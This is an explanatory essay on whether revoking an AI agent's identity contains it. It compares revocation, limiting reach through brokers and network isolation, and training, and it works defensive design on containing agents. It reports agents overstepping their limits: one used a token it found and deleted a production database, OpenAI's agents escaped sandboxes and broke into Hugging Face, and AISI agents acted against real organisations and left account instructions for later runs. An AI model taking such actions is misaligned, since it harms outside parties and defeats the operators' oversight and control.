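# Credentials an AI agent finds and credentials it was given: does revoking an agent's identity still contain it?

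## How credentials are issued, found and revoked

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task largely by itself, reading files, running commands and calling other services. Those services require proof that the caller is allowed to act. A *credential* is anything a system accepts as this proof, such as a password, an API key (a secret string that a program sends with its requests), an access token, a certificate or a private key. The operator, the person or company running the agent, gives it the credentials it needs for its task and plans to stop the agent, if necessary, by cancelling them.

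In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a rental management platform, used a credential that nobody had given it. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a credential mismatch in the company's staging environment, the copy of a system that developers use for testing. It searched for another credential and found a token for the hosting provider Railway in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The founder, Jer Crane, did not know that it also authorized every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deletion, according to his account in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*. The agent deleted the production database and all its backups in nine seconds, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding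 Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

If Crane had cancelled the agent's own credentials a minute earlier but left the program running, the Railway token would still have worked. It belonged to PocketOS and served another purpose, so no list of the agent's credentials would have included it. *Identity-based revocation* means stopping an agent by cancelling its registered identity and every credential issued under that identity. Whether this still contains an agent therefore depends on what other credentials the agent has found.

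### One token from issue to cancellation

One of the stricter definitions of *credential* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an object that authoritatively binds an identity to an authenticator "possessed and controlled by a subscriber". That definition ties a credential to its rightful holder. Many of the credentials that agents handle lack that tie because they are *bearer tokens*, which work for whoever presents them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gives the standard definition, under which any party in possession of the token can use it in any way that any other party in possession of it can, without having to prove possession of a cryptographic key.

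Suppose a developer wants an agent to fix bugs in one project on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, and gives it an access token. GitHub is the token's *issuer*, which means it creates the token and later decides whether to accept it. The developer is the *owner*. On the form described in GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, the developer names the token, sets an expiry date (or none, if the organisation's policy allows it), picks the repositories it can access and sets permissions to read, write or admin. These choices define the token's *scope*. The scope can limit the owner's existing access but not extend it, so an admin permission has no extra effect if the owner isn't an administrator. An organisation can also require its approval for the token, and until it approves, the token can read only public material. GitHub still offers an older "classic" type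 of token, which can reach every repository its owner can.

The developer copies the resulting token into the agent's configuration, and the agent then sends it with each request. GitHub's command-line tools also ask for a username, but GitHub uses only the token to authenticate requests.

The organisation's audit log records each action. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists the fields recorded, including the actor, the token's scopes and a hash of the token, which is a fingerprint that identifies the token without revealing it. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* explains how an investigator who learns that a token has leaked can search for its hash to find every event associated with it. This search is useful, but the investigator has to know which token to look for, and a thief's requests carry the same account name and hash as the owner's.

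GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* lists several ways the token can stop working. GitHub revokes it on its expiry date, after a year without use, or when somebody pushes it to a public repository. The developer can delete it at any time, and anyone who finds it can submit it for revocation without logging in. Nobody can restore it afterwards, so a developer who still needs access makes a new one. Deliberately replacing a credential so that the old one stops working is called *rotation*. It is the standard remedy for a leak because it disables every copy of the old credential, including copies the owner doesn't know about. On GitHub, deleting a token also deletes any deploy keys (separate keys for access to a repository) created with it.

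In other systems, revocation may not take effect immediately. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a NIST draft (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), distinguishes stateful systems from stateless ones. In a stateful system, applications check the current state of each session with a central server, so a revocation there takes effect everywhere. In a stateless system, the token itself lists its issuer, the user, the service it is for and the period when it is valid, all under a digital signature. The service checks the signature and the dates without contacting the issuer. This suits very large systems, but the issuer often cannot revoke a token before it expires. The draft describes cutting off all of a user's access tokens as extremely complicated if not technically impossible. It recommends keeping tokens short-lived, with access tokens generally lasting no more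 than an hour. An operator who revokes an agent's identity in such a system may therefore have to wait for the agent's existing tokens to expire.

### Four kinds of credential, by origin

So far the agent has held only *given credentials*, which its operator issued to it for its task. A *found credential*, such as the Railway token, is one issued to someone else, or for another purpose, that the agent comes across or extracts. A *minted credential* is a new one that the agent produces itself, for example with a stolen *signing key*, the secret a service uses to mark tokens as genuine. An agent can also open a *self-registered account* with an outside service, in its own name or an invented one, and receive valid credentials for it.

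| Kind | Who knows it exists | Who can cancel it | Whose name the logs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | The operator and the issuer | The operator or the issuer | The agent's, or that of a person who lent it their own |
| Found | The issuer, and the owner unless they have forgotten it | The owner or the issuer | The owner's |
| Minted with a stolen signing key | At first, perhaps only the agent | The service, by withdrawing the signing key | Whatever name the agent put in the token |
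| Self-registered account | The agent and the outside service | The outside service, or whoever holds the login | The name entered at sign-up |

The top row is less clear-cut in practice. NIST's *Back to the Future*, by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes a common pattern in which people give agents their own personal or company credentials. The agent's actions then appear in the logs as the person's, and revoking the credential locks out both. Fisher and Galluzzo propose giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of whoever operates it.

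Revoking a found credential depends largely on who owns it. PocketOS owned the Railway token and could have cancelled it if anyone there had known what it gave access to or that the agent would look for it. An operator whose agent finds an outsider's key is in a harder position, because it may not know the key exists and has to ask someone else to revoke it. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that after OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI got in touch to have credentials revoked and learned that they already had been.

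Minting credentials is the rarest of these and the hardest to undo. The known large cases involve human attackers. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in December 2020, in which intruders exposed signing certificates and minted statements of identity that other systems accepted as valid. In a separate attack, foreign intruders used a signing key stolen from a vendor's commercial service. Faulty checks allowed the key to work for the vendor's government customers too, and the intruders took more than 60,000 emails from a single agency. In Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*, Galluzzo says that a compromised signing key makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with because the forgeries look legitimate.

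Short expiry times do little when someone else holds the signing key, because they can make a new token when the last one expires. The service has to stop trusting the key, which also invalidates the genuine tokens signed with it. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want services to replace signing keys on a schedule regardless, at least every 30 days where a cloud provider uses the same keys across many customers, and at least once a year for a system that an agency runs on its own premises. Even the shorter schedule could leave an agent with a working key for up to 30 days, which is a long time.

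An account that an agent registers for itself involves no stolen or leaked credentials, so it may look normal to the service that hosts it. The operator can find out about the account only by watching what the agent does, and rotating every key the operator owns would not affect it.

### The containment argument and its second premise

The argument for relying on revocation is that revoking an agent's identity removes the access issued under that identity, so the agent can no longer do anything on the systems it was using.

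To conclude that revoking an agent's identity contains it, the argument needs a second premise, that all the access the agent can use was issued under that identity. Revocation removes only the access issued under the identity, so the agent keeps any other access it has.

That premise is easy to leave unstated because it is nearly always true of ordinary software. A payroll script uses the key in its configuration file and does not look for others if that key fails. Agents sometimes do. Fisher and Galluzzo, who favour strong agent identities, warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit vulnerabilities or "find orphaned credentials to escalate privileges".

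Under the IETF's *Global Token Revocation* (2026), a draft from the organization that sets technical standards for the internet, the body of a revocation request contains only an identifier for the subject whose tokens should be revoked. Such a request can revoke tokens the sender has lost track of, provided they belong to that subject, but it misses a token the agent found, because that token belongs to somebody else. GitHub's *Revocation* describes a request in which the sender submits the tokens themselves and does not need to own them. This works on a found token, but only if the sender has a copy. Neither kind of request helps an operator who knows that its agent has obtained a credential but does not know which one.

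An operator cannot settle the second premise from its own records either, because they list *G* but not what the agent has read, copied or signed up for since it started. *A* also includes any way in that needs no credential, such as a flaw in a server's software.

Revocation is still useful, because removing *G* usually removes most of what an agent can do. What remains may be trivial or expire within the hour, but it may also include a token that can delete a company's database. Some operators can also shut down the machine the agent runs on or cut off its access to the underlying model. This doesn't depend on the premise in the same way, but it does require that the agent hasn't started a copy of itself elsewhere.

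### Where the evidence comes from, and three views

*Secret scanning*, the automated search of code, files or web pages for exposed credentials, can be used to estimate how many usable keys an agent could reach. Some issuers run their own scans. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, scans public repositories for its customers' tokens and revokes those it finds (*API tokens are revoked automatically when used in public spaces*). A string that looks like a key may not open anything, so some scanners also check whether the service still accepts it. A key that passes is a *live secret*. GitGuardian, which sells scanning, lists such a check in the detector entry in *GitHub Fine Grained Personal Access Token*. It reports that 64% of the valid secrets it first found in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

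Security tests can show whether agents are able to use such keys. In a *capture-the-flag exercise*, the solver must break into a target to retrieve a hidden string, which proves that the break-in succeeded. A *cyber range* is a larger test of attack or defence on a simulated network of several machines, where credentials taken from one machine may give access to the next. Both measure what an agent can do when told to attack. Evidence of what an agent does with someone else's key during an ordinary job comes mostly from incidents.

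Three competing views of containment differ mainly in how they treat the second premise. One view, *revoke identities*, focuses on *G*. It holds that operators should register every agent, issue all credentials under that registration, and make cancellation fast and complete. NIST (2026) has begun work in this direction with a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation, which was open for public comment until April 2.

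People who would rather *limit reach* try to design systems so that the second premise holds, by keeping the agent away from stray keys and from the places those keys open. One version also keeps the agent from holding the credentials it was given. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe a product of their own company in which the agent only names the service it wants and separate software attaches the key. They acknowledge that this does not narrow what the key allows, so an agent that never sees a secret can still ask for an authorised but destructive operation.

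The remaining view is that developers should *shape conduct* by training models not to use other people's keys. Under this approach, agents will sometimes have access nobody meant them to have, and developers rely on them not to use it.

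## The case for containing agents by revoking their identities

When an employee leaves a large company, an administrator closes their account in the company's *identity provider*, the central service that checks who people are before they can use email, payroll and other systems. Closing that one account shuts the person out of all of those systems. People who favour identity-based revocation want to stop agents the same way. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the non-profit OpenID Foundation, recommends that companies treat an agent as a non-human employee and off-board it in a structured, verifiable way.

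Revoking an agent's identity is appealing partly because it doesn't rely on the agent behaving well. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, argue that even if a model is tricked or misaligned, the permissions on each resource still limit the harm it can do. That is true of the access a company gives its agent, but supporters need a separate answer for keys the agent finds.

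Support for the view is broad, but much of it comes from people who sell identity software. One vendor, WorkOS, supported South's time on the OpenID paper. Another, Entrust, calls for every agent to have a unique identity and a human owner in its *Agentic AI Reference Architecture*. South names Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Okta's AIM among the products that already let companies approve and audit agents much as they do people. All these firms would gain if every agent needed a registered identity. NIST has no such interest, but its work is at an early stage. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), consists mostly of questions, including how to issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk, Galluzzo's *Advancing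 Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible, is still using its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's term for AI), to invite comments that will inform a draft project description.

Neither the concept paper nor South's paper reports a test in which an operator tried to cut off a running agent, so the case for revocation is based on how the standards are supposed to work.

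### From registration to cancellation

One of South's examples is an agent that sets up a new employee over several days or weeks. It orders hardware from the IT department, creates a record in the HR system and enrols the person in benefits programmes. To be able to stop the agent, the company first registers it with the identity provider, which gives the agent its own identifier.

The identifier should belong to one running copy of the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving IDs to *instances*, such as a single chat session, because otherwise it may be unclear whom to investigate after an incident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that two instances of the same model can serve different users and behave differently, so an operator may want to stop one and leave the other running. An ID could also link an agent to any sub-agents it creates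 for parts of its task.

Next, the company ties the agent to a responsible person. South, Marro and colleagues do this with three tokens. The first describes the user and is the kind people already use for everyday logins. The second describes the agent. The user signs the third, a *delegation token*, which refers to the other two and authorizes the agent to act for the user. It can list limits on the agent's authority and should specify when it expires or where to handle its revocation. A service that receives the delegation token can see both the user and the agent, and the company can later cancel the agent without affecting the user's account.

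The company then decides what the agent's credentials allow. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as read-only access to one directory. They would build security on resource limits, because ordinary software can enforce them exactly, while a language model may misread an instruction about "sensitive data". A model can help by translating a plain-English instruction into formal rules for a person to check.

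Supporters also want credentials to expire quickly, but an agent at PocketOS did a lot of damage in nine seconds. South considers time limits alone ill-suited to agents this fast and suggests also capping the number of operations a credential allows. A cap of 20 operations would limit the damage even if revocation came late, although a single bad operation can delete a database.

The agent's requests pass through a checkpoint, such as a gateway in front of the company's applications, which logs each request and allows or blocks it. Delegation tokens let the gateway record both who authorized an action and which agent carried it out, instead of logging everything under the user's name.

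If something goes wrong, the company cancels the agent centrally. South separates *revocation*, which ends the agent's current access, from *de-provisioning*, which permanently removes its identity and everything attached to it. After revocation alone, an agent that is still registered may be able to get new tokens. To de-provision the agent, the company can send a delete command using SCIM, a standard that many companies already use to open and close employees' accounts across applications. An experimental extension to SCIM adds agents as a type of account, and Booth and colleagues list SCIM as a possible way to revoke agents' identities across systems.

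The cancellation then has to reach every service that might still accept the agent's tokens. This is especially difficult for stateless systems, which don't check back with the issuer. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework defines messages that the identity provider can send to notify other services of a revocation in close to real time. Another emerging protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, lets the provider instruct a service to end a particular account's session. A service that receives these messages can refuse a token before it expires.

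If all of this works, the company can shut the agent out of dozens of applications with one command instead of searching for each token by hand. This is especially useful for an agent that has collected access over weeks of running.

### Making a found key useless

Suppose the onboarding agent has also read a payroll key in a configuration file. Supporters' best answer is to redesign the key so that a copy of it is useless.

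In the NIST post on agent identity, Fisher and Galluzzo trace the problem to companies' old habit of leaving keys unprotected in configuration files, documents and logs that many people and programs can read. Most of these keys are bearer credentials, and the rush to try out agents encourages companies to create more keys.

The alternative is a token that works only for its rightful holder. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines one method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), as an extension to OAuth. OAuth is the standard by which one program gets permission to use an account at another. Before asking for a token, a program creates a pair of linked keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the issuer, which ties the token to that public key. The program must then attach a newly signed proof to every request. The proof covers the request's type, its destination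 address, the time and a fingerprint of the token, and includes a unique identifier that helps the service detect a repeated proof. The service checks the signature against the public key tied to the token and refuses the request if they don't match.

An agent that copies such a token from a log also needs the program's private key. If the program keeps that key in storage that doesn't let anyone extract it, the token on its own is "inert", as WorkOS puts it. Copying a proof too helps little, because a proof works for only one kind of request to one address and soon expires.

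*RFC 8705*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes another method, *mutual TLS*. When the program opens an encrypted connection, it presents a certificate and proves that it has the matching private key. If the token is tied to a different certificate, the service must reject the request.

Both methods are already in use. According to WorkOS, the social network Bluesky's login protocol requires DPoP for every authorized request. FAPI, the OpenID Foundation's security profile for bank transfers and other high-risk transactions, requires tokens bound by one method or the other.

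Better still, a program might have no stored key for an agent to find. With *workload identity*, the infrastructure that runs a program confirms its identity. South's example is SPIFFE, a standard format for such identities, and SPIRE, the software that issues them. SPIRE identifies a program and gives it a short-lived identity document, which it replaces automatically. The program can use this document to prove its identity to other services without an API key in a file. Fisher and Galluzzo point out that many companies already run short-lived agents, but not all of them give those agents equally short-lived credentials.

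### Two copied credentials

Suppose a company's backup program uses a credential to reach a storage service. At 9:00 an agent doing unrelated work reads the program's files and copies the credential. At 10:00 the company notices the agent misbehaving and deletes the agent's identity.

If the credential is an API key with no expiry date, it still works for the agent after the agent's identity is revoked, because the key belongs to the backup program. The agent keeps that access until somebody rotates the key, which could take years, judging by GitGuardian's figures.

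Now suppose the credential is a ten-minute token, issued at 8:58 and bound to a private key in protected hardware on the backup server. The agent tries the token at 9:01 and gets an error because it cannot sign the required proof with that key. The token expires at 9:08 and the backup program obtains another, so by 10:00 the company no longer needs to cancel the token the agent found.

Binding provides most of the protection here, because without it the agent would have had eight minutes of access, more than 50 times as long as the PocketOS agent needed. But binding fails if the backup program keeps its private key in a file beside the token, because the agent can copy both. If the agent also copies a *refresh token*, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, it may be able to renew its access after the ten minutes end.

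| What the agent copied at 9:00 | 9:01 | 9:30 | 10:01, after the company deletes the agent's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key with no expiry date | Works | Works | Works |
| Ten-minute bearer token | Works | Expired | Expired |
| Ten-minute bound token, private key out of reach | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Ten-minute bound token and its private key | Works | Expired, unless the agent can renew it | Expired, unless the agent can renew it |

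Deleting the agent's identity doesn't change the outcome in any row. Supporters have a good answer to the problem of found keys, but it depends on how the key's owner and issuer designed the key before the agent found it.

### Services the operator does not control

A company that binds all its tokens protects its systems from any agent, including the company's own. But binding them does not protect an outside service that still accepts bearer keys, however carefully the company registered its agent.

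Much of the work so far concentrates on the easier case. Booth and colleagues limit their project to enterprises, where organisations have more control over agents and the systems they access, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. South considers existing methods effective within a single *trust domain*, a set of systems that rely on one authority to establish who is who. These methods have large gaps across several domains. A SPIFFE identity, for example, depends on knowledge of the infrastructure that issued it, which an outside company can't see.

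Revocation is harder when agents delegate to other agents. Some token formats let an agent create a narrower version of its token and hand it to a sub-agent without contacting the issuer. If the user then revokes the first agent's access, there is no clear and immediate way to cancel the tokens further down the chain, and South calls revocation in these designs "largely unsolved". *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, also finds that when one agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the authority back to a person.

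Agents can also get credentials without their operator registering them. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, has allowed any program to register itself with a server and receive credentials. South regards this as a critical flaw because it creates large numbers of anonymous clients with no link to an accountable person. A service could require an agent ID, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that this is difficult for services that also deal with ordinary software, which has no such ID.

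Supporters have several replies. When agents delegate to sub-agents, a company can make each agent request its sub-agent's token from a central server, which slows the work but makes revocation simpler. For older services, South suggests a gateway that accepts an agent's modern identity token and exchanges it for the plain API key the service requires. The agent never has to hold the key, but the key still exists and the company has to guard the gateway. Large platforms also have their own reasons to demand accountable agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* predicts that customers will prefer services with a responsible person behind them, and that platforms will want protection from people who open many fake accounts.

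Adoption may well follow among banks, large platforms and big employers. It is harder to see what would persuade a small hosting company whose customers like simple keys. Fisher and Galluzzo accept that for consumer services, the secure option will also have to be the easy one. Even after adoption, bearer keys already stored in files would keep working until someone cancelled them.

### When the holder or the issuer is compromised

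Anything that controls the program holding a bound token's private key can still use the token. Fett and colleagues discuss an attacker who runs a malicious script inside a web application. The script doesn't need to steal the private key, because it can have the application sign proofs for it. Fett and colleagues think preventing the break-in is most likely the only feasible defence at this level, and they put the problem outside DPoP's scope.

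An agent can end up in the same position without breaking into anything. Fisher and Galluzzo describe people who, for convenience, run agents on their own computers under their own user accounts. Such an agent may be able to run any program its user can, including one that signs requests with the user's private key. Agents that operate a web browser pose a related problem because they click and type as a person would. South says this bypasses the controls on programming interfaces and makes the agents' actions nearly impossible to distinguish from the user's.

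Binding still helps the company here. If a service requires each proof to include an unpredictable value that the service has just chosen, nobody can prepare proofs in advance and use them elsewhere. The misuse then has to go through the program that holds the key, so stopping that program stops the misuse. With a copied bearer key, there might be no such program to stop. Fisher and Galluzzo also recommend running local agents inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment that restricts what they can touch. This is sensible advice, but it contains the agent by isolating it, and a company that did it well would have less need for revocation.

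The scheme also depends on the issuer keeping its signing keys secure. An agent with a stolen signing key could mint a token and bind it to its own private key, so the token would pass the proof-of-possession check too. In Fierce Network, Galluzzo recommends keeping signing keys out of unsecured storage and destroying them completely once they are out of use. Supporters can fairly add that a company has a better chance of guarding a few signing keys than thousands of API keys scattered through its files. But a stolen signing key could also do more damage, because it could open every service that trusts the issuer.

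## The case for limiting what an agent can reach

An operator can't make every outside service replace its bearer keys, but it usually controls the environment its agent runs in. People who want to limit an agent's reach therefore start by keeping usable keys out of that environment and blocking the agent's connections to services that would accept them. If both measures work, it matters much less which keys the agent finds.

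Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* compares limiting what an agent can reach with supervising it. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask for the user's permission at each step. Users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Training and filters change what a model tends to do, but they miss some cases. A key that never enters the agent's sandbox can't leak from it, regardless of who or what is at fault.

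In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's safeguards had no sign of an attack to detect, because the instructions came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only controls on Claude's environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

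Many agents have no such protection. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, finds that many agent frameworks still guide developers to store API keys unencrypted in environment variables, settings that programs read when they run. *Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) adds that an agent can be persuaded to disregard the controls that guard its keys.

### Keeping keys in a broker

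A *broker* is separate software that attaches keys to an agent's requests, like the product that Kenney and colleagues describe. For example, an agent that needs a list of open bugs sends its request to the broker without a key. The broker checks the request against its rules and fetches the key from a protected store called a *vault*. It then attaches the key and passes the request to the bug tracker, and the agent gets back only the list.

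Anthropic moved to this design for Managed Agents, its hosted agent service. In the original version, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container (an isolated software environment) as the credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* considers narrowing each token's scope, but notes that this relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps improving. Instead, the company put the tokens in a vault outside the sandbox where Claude's code runs. For code repositories, the setup software uses the token to copy and connect the repository, so the agent can fetch and submit code without handling the token.

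*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where an audit found keys scattered across startup scripts, project folders and configuration files that anyone on the machine could read. Its design places a small broker beside each agent to limit how many requests the agent can make, where it can send them and how large they can be. As with bound tokens, someone who takes over the agent can't use the keys elsewhere. They can use them only through the broker, so shutting it down ends the misuse.

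A stricter broker would permit the agent only a narrowly defined action instead of general use of a key, as Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose in *CapSeal*. They built a prototype and planned tests of it against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent reads.

### A test of one vault

Kenney and colleagues ran a small test of their company's vault. They first divide the way a key leads to harm into five stages:

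1. **Introduction.** Somebody puts a reusable key in a prompt, a file or a tool's settings.
2. **Propagation.** Copies spread to the conversation history, logs, stored memory and generated code.
3. **Trigger.** A planted instruction or an ordinary model error leads the agent to reveal or misuse the key.
4. **Execution.** The service accepts the key and carries out whatever the key allows.
5. **Persistence.** The key goes on working outside the original agent, session or company.

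A vault can eliminate the first two stages, because a key that never enters the agent's surroundings can't spread through them. Kenney and colleagues don't think a vault alone can deal with the last two.

On 27 September 2026 they ran two experiments inside the product's sandbox, one connected to GitHub and the other to FRED, an economic data service. They recorded the expected result of each probe in advance. Some probes searched for keys in the sandbox, including its 20 environment variables and 12 file locations where programs often keep credentials. Others used three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and two unrelated APIs to check whether the vault would send a key to the wrong place.

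A sandbox with no working network would have passed most of these probes, so Kenney and colleagues also required a real GitHub request to succeed. It did, even though the code that made it held no key. All 16 probes, which covered seven types of control, had the expected security outcome. The agent couldn't use FRED because the vault put the key in the wrong part of the request, but nothing leaked.

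Sixteen probes show that the design can work, but not how well it would withstand a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues leave independent penetration testing for later. They also scored the risks with and without the vault, on a scale up to 25. With the vault, the risk of an agent discovering a credential in its runtime fell from 20 to 4, while the risk from a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the difference makes sense because hiding a credential doesn't reduce the access it gives.

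### Blocking the route out

A broker protects only the keys stored in it. If an agent finds a stranger's key on a public website, the operator's broker can't prevent the agent from using it. The remaining defence is to stop the agent from reaching any service that would accept the key.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) combines the two measures. Its gateway can check only the requests that pass through it, so the agent runs on an internal network where the gateway is the only way out. *aiAuthZ* ranks its broker as the stronger protection. That seems right for the operator's own keys, but the network restriction protects more against keys the operator doesn't know about.

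Operators usually restrict an agent's network access by blocking all outbound connections except the few a task needs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations to run cyber evaluations this way when they test unreleased Anthropic models that have reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox can connect only to the model's API, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic also asks the testers to verify this setup before every evaluation. It blocks outbound traffic from its own computing clusters by default too.

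Each allowed destination needs scrutiny too. An outsider showed Anthropic that Claude Cowork, its desktop agent, could upload a user's files to a stranger's Anthropic account. The network controls allowed the upload because the approved list included Anthropic's own interface, which the product needs to work. The company now thinks of approving an address as permitting anything that can be done there. It fixed the problem by adding a checkpoint that passes only requests carrying the token issued for that session. The checkpoint would also reject a key to that service that the agent had found elsewhere.

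Internal services can also give an agent a path to the internet, even when it has no direct connection. Agents that write software often need code packages from the internet, so a company may run a service that fetches packages for them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting flaws in such a service.

### What OpenAI and AISI changed

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a plan based on the possibility that agents could compromise any single machine or service. High-risk code must now run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that restricts access to the real one underneath. The sandbox and the surrounding cluster separately restrict the code's network access. Other controls are meant to stop an agent, or a service it has taken over, from changing its own network limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting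 services that agents can still reach.

The plan also adds tripwires, which are decoys that an agent doing legitimate work has no reason to touch. A decoy key, for instance, could reveal that an agent is trying keys it finds. Staff will get tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or task.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access for a cyber test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. The report states that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access. It is also adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges and monitoring that can block an out-of-scope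 action as it happens.

Much of this was still under way when the two organisations described it. On 1 October AISI published an update on the changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

### Stopping the computation

Revoking an agent's identity leaves the program running, so it can try another credential. Shutting down the program, or the model that chooses its actions, stops all the agent's requests. The operator doesn't have to know which credentials the agent holds, wait for them to expire or ask a third party to revoke them.

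On 5 July, after agents had taken over the package service, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt service. After OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on 20 July, it blocked the evaluation from running. It reported that all workloads using that family of research models had been shut down by 23 July, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

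The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI itself restarted the evaluations after the first response. Still, cancelling credentials did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for other ways in, whereas stopping a model also stops it from looking.

To halt an agent, the operator has to find every running copy. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, OpenAI found and shut down another saved version from the same model family. This is one reason to halt agents by type instead of one copy at a time. An operator may be running hundreds of copies, and stopping only the one that set off an alarm leaves the others free to use whatever it shared with them.

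Shutting down an agent doesn't remove what it leaves behind, either. AISI ended all its evaluation runs and isolated the relevant machines within an hour of the alert. Before then, one agent had left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents had found and used them. At OpenAI, agents running a different model used signing-key material left by earlier runs to regain administrator access on 19 July. So the operator still has to cancel keys and close accounts after a shutdown.

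An outside victim can't use this remedy at all. Hugging Face could cancel its stolen keys, but only OpenAI could turn off OpenAI's models.

Halting may also come too late. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. That could cut short an intrusion lasting days, but it would be far too slow for a case like PocketOS. Anthropic has built a faster check for its cyber evaluations. A classifier blocks an escape attempt before the action runs, then ends the task and alerts a person.

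### Necessary access and unnoticed gaps

An agent with no keys and no network access would be the most secure, but it would be useless for most jobs. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that even security tests sometimes need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. Irregular tests models for AI developers, so it has an interest in keeping such tests possible, but its point is fair.

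Restrictions also slow work. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new controls, and a significant number of its workloads were still paused in mid-August. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) of the monitored workloads.

A broker will still pass on a harmful request if its rules and the key allow it. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend that software outside the model check each operation against fixed rules, and that a person approve deletions, transfers and other serious actions. Human approval works better if requests are rare. Anthropic let Claude Code work freely inside a sandbox, which cut its permission prompts by 84% and gave users fewer chances to make a careless decision.

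The objection that operators may not know their barriers have gaps is harder to answer. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI tested several models against a staging copy of its own research platform. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, models found an error in the platform's isolation that let one user reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, although a more advanced one caught some of it.

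This was an expert organisation examining its own system, and the error applied to the live platform too. Irregular had mistakenly left internet access open in a test. This led to incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, so spot checks would rarely have found them. Anthropic's standard isolation software worked but its custom network filter failed, which suggests that operators should be most suspicious of parts they built themselves. Isolation can also hide problems. Some of Anthropic's business customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine.

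Supporters reply with *defence in depth*, the use of several barriers so that one failure doesn't release the agent. Suppose each of two barriers has a 1% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, but if one mistake can disable both, the chance may be close to 1%. OpenAI therefore wants its network layers to be independent and plans to have its own models attack them continuously. AISI's £150 discovery supports the plan for continuous attacks, since a defender can run the same search before an agent does.

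Layers of defense are hard to make independent when an agent searches every layer for weaknesses and combines them. Several barriers are still clearly better than one, and Anthropic admits that its evaluations had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

Extra barriers help least with access the operator meant to give. An agent allowed to edit a production database through a broker can ruin the data without finding a key or crossing a boundary. Fixed rules can block obvious disasters, such as deleting every record, but they can't catch every wrong edit the agent is allowed to make, so a lot still depends on what the agent chooses to do.

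## The case for training agents to leave other people's keys alone

A key does no harm while nobody uses it, so if an agent comes across a stranger's password in a log file and carries on with its task, its operator has nothing to undo. People who want to shape agents' conduct would therefore train models to recognise a credential that belongs to someone else, leave it alone and tell a person about it.

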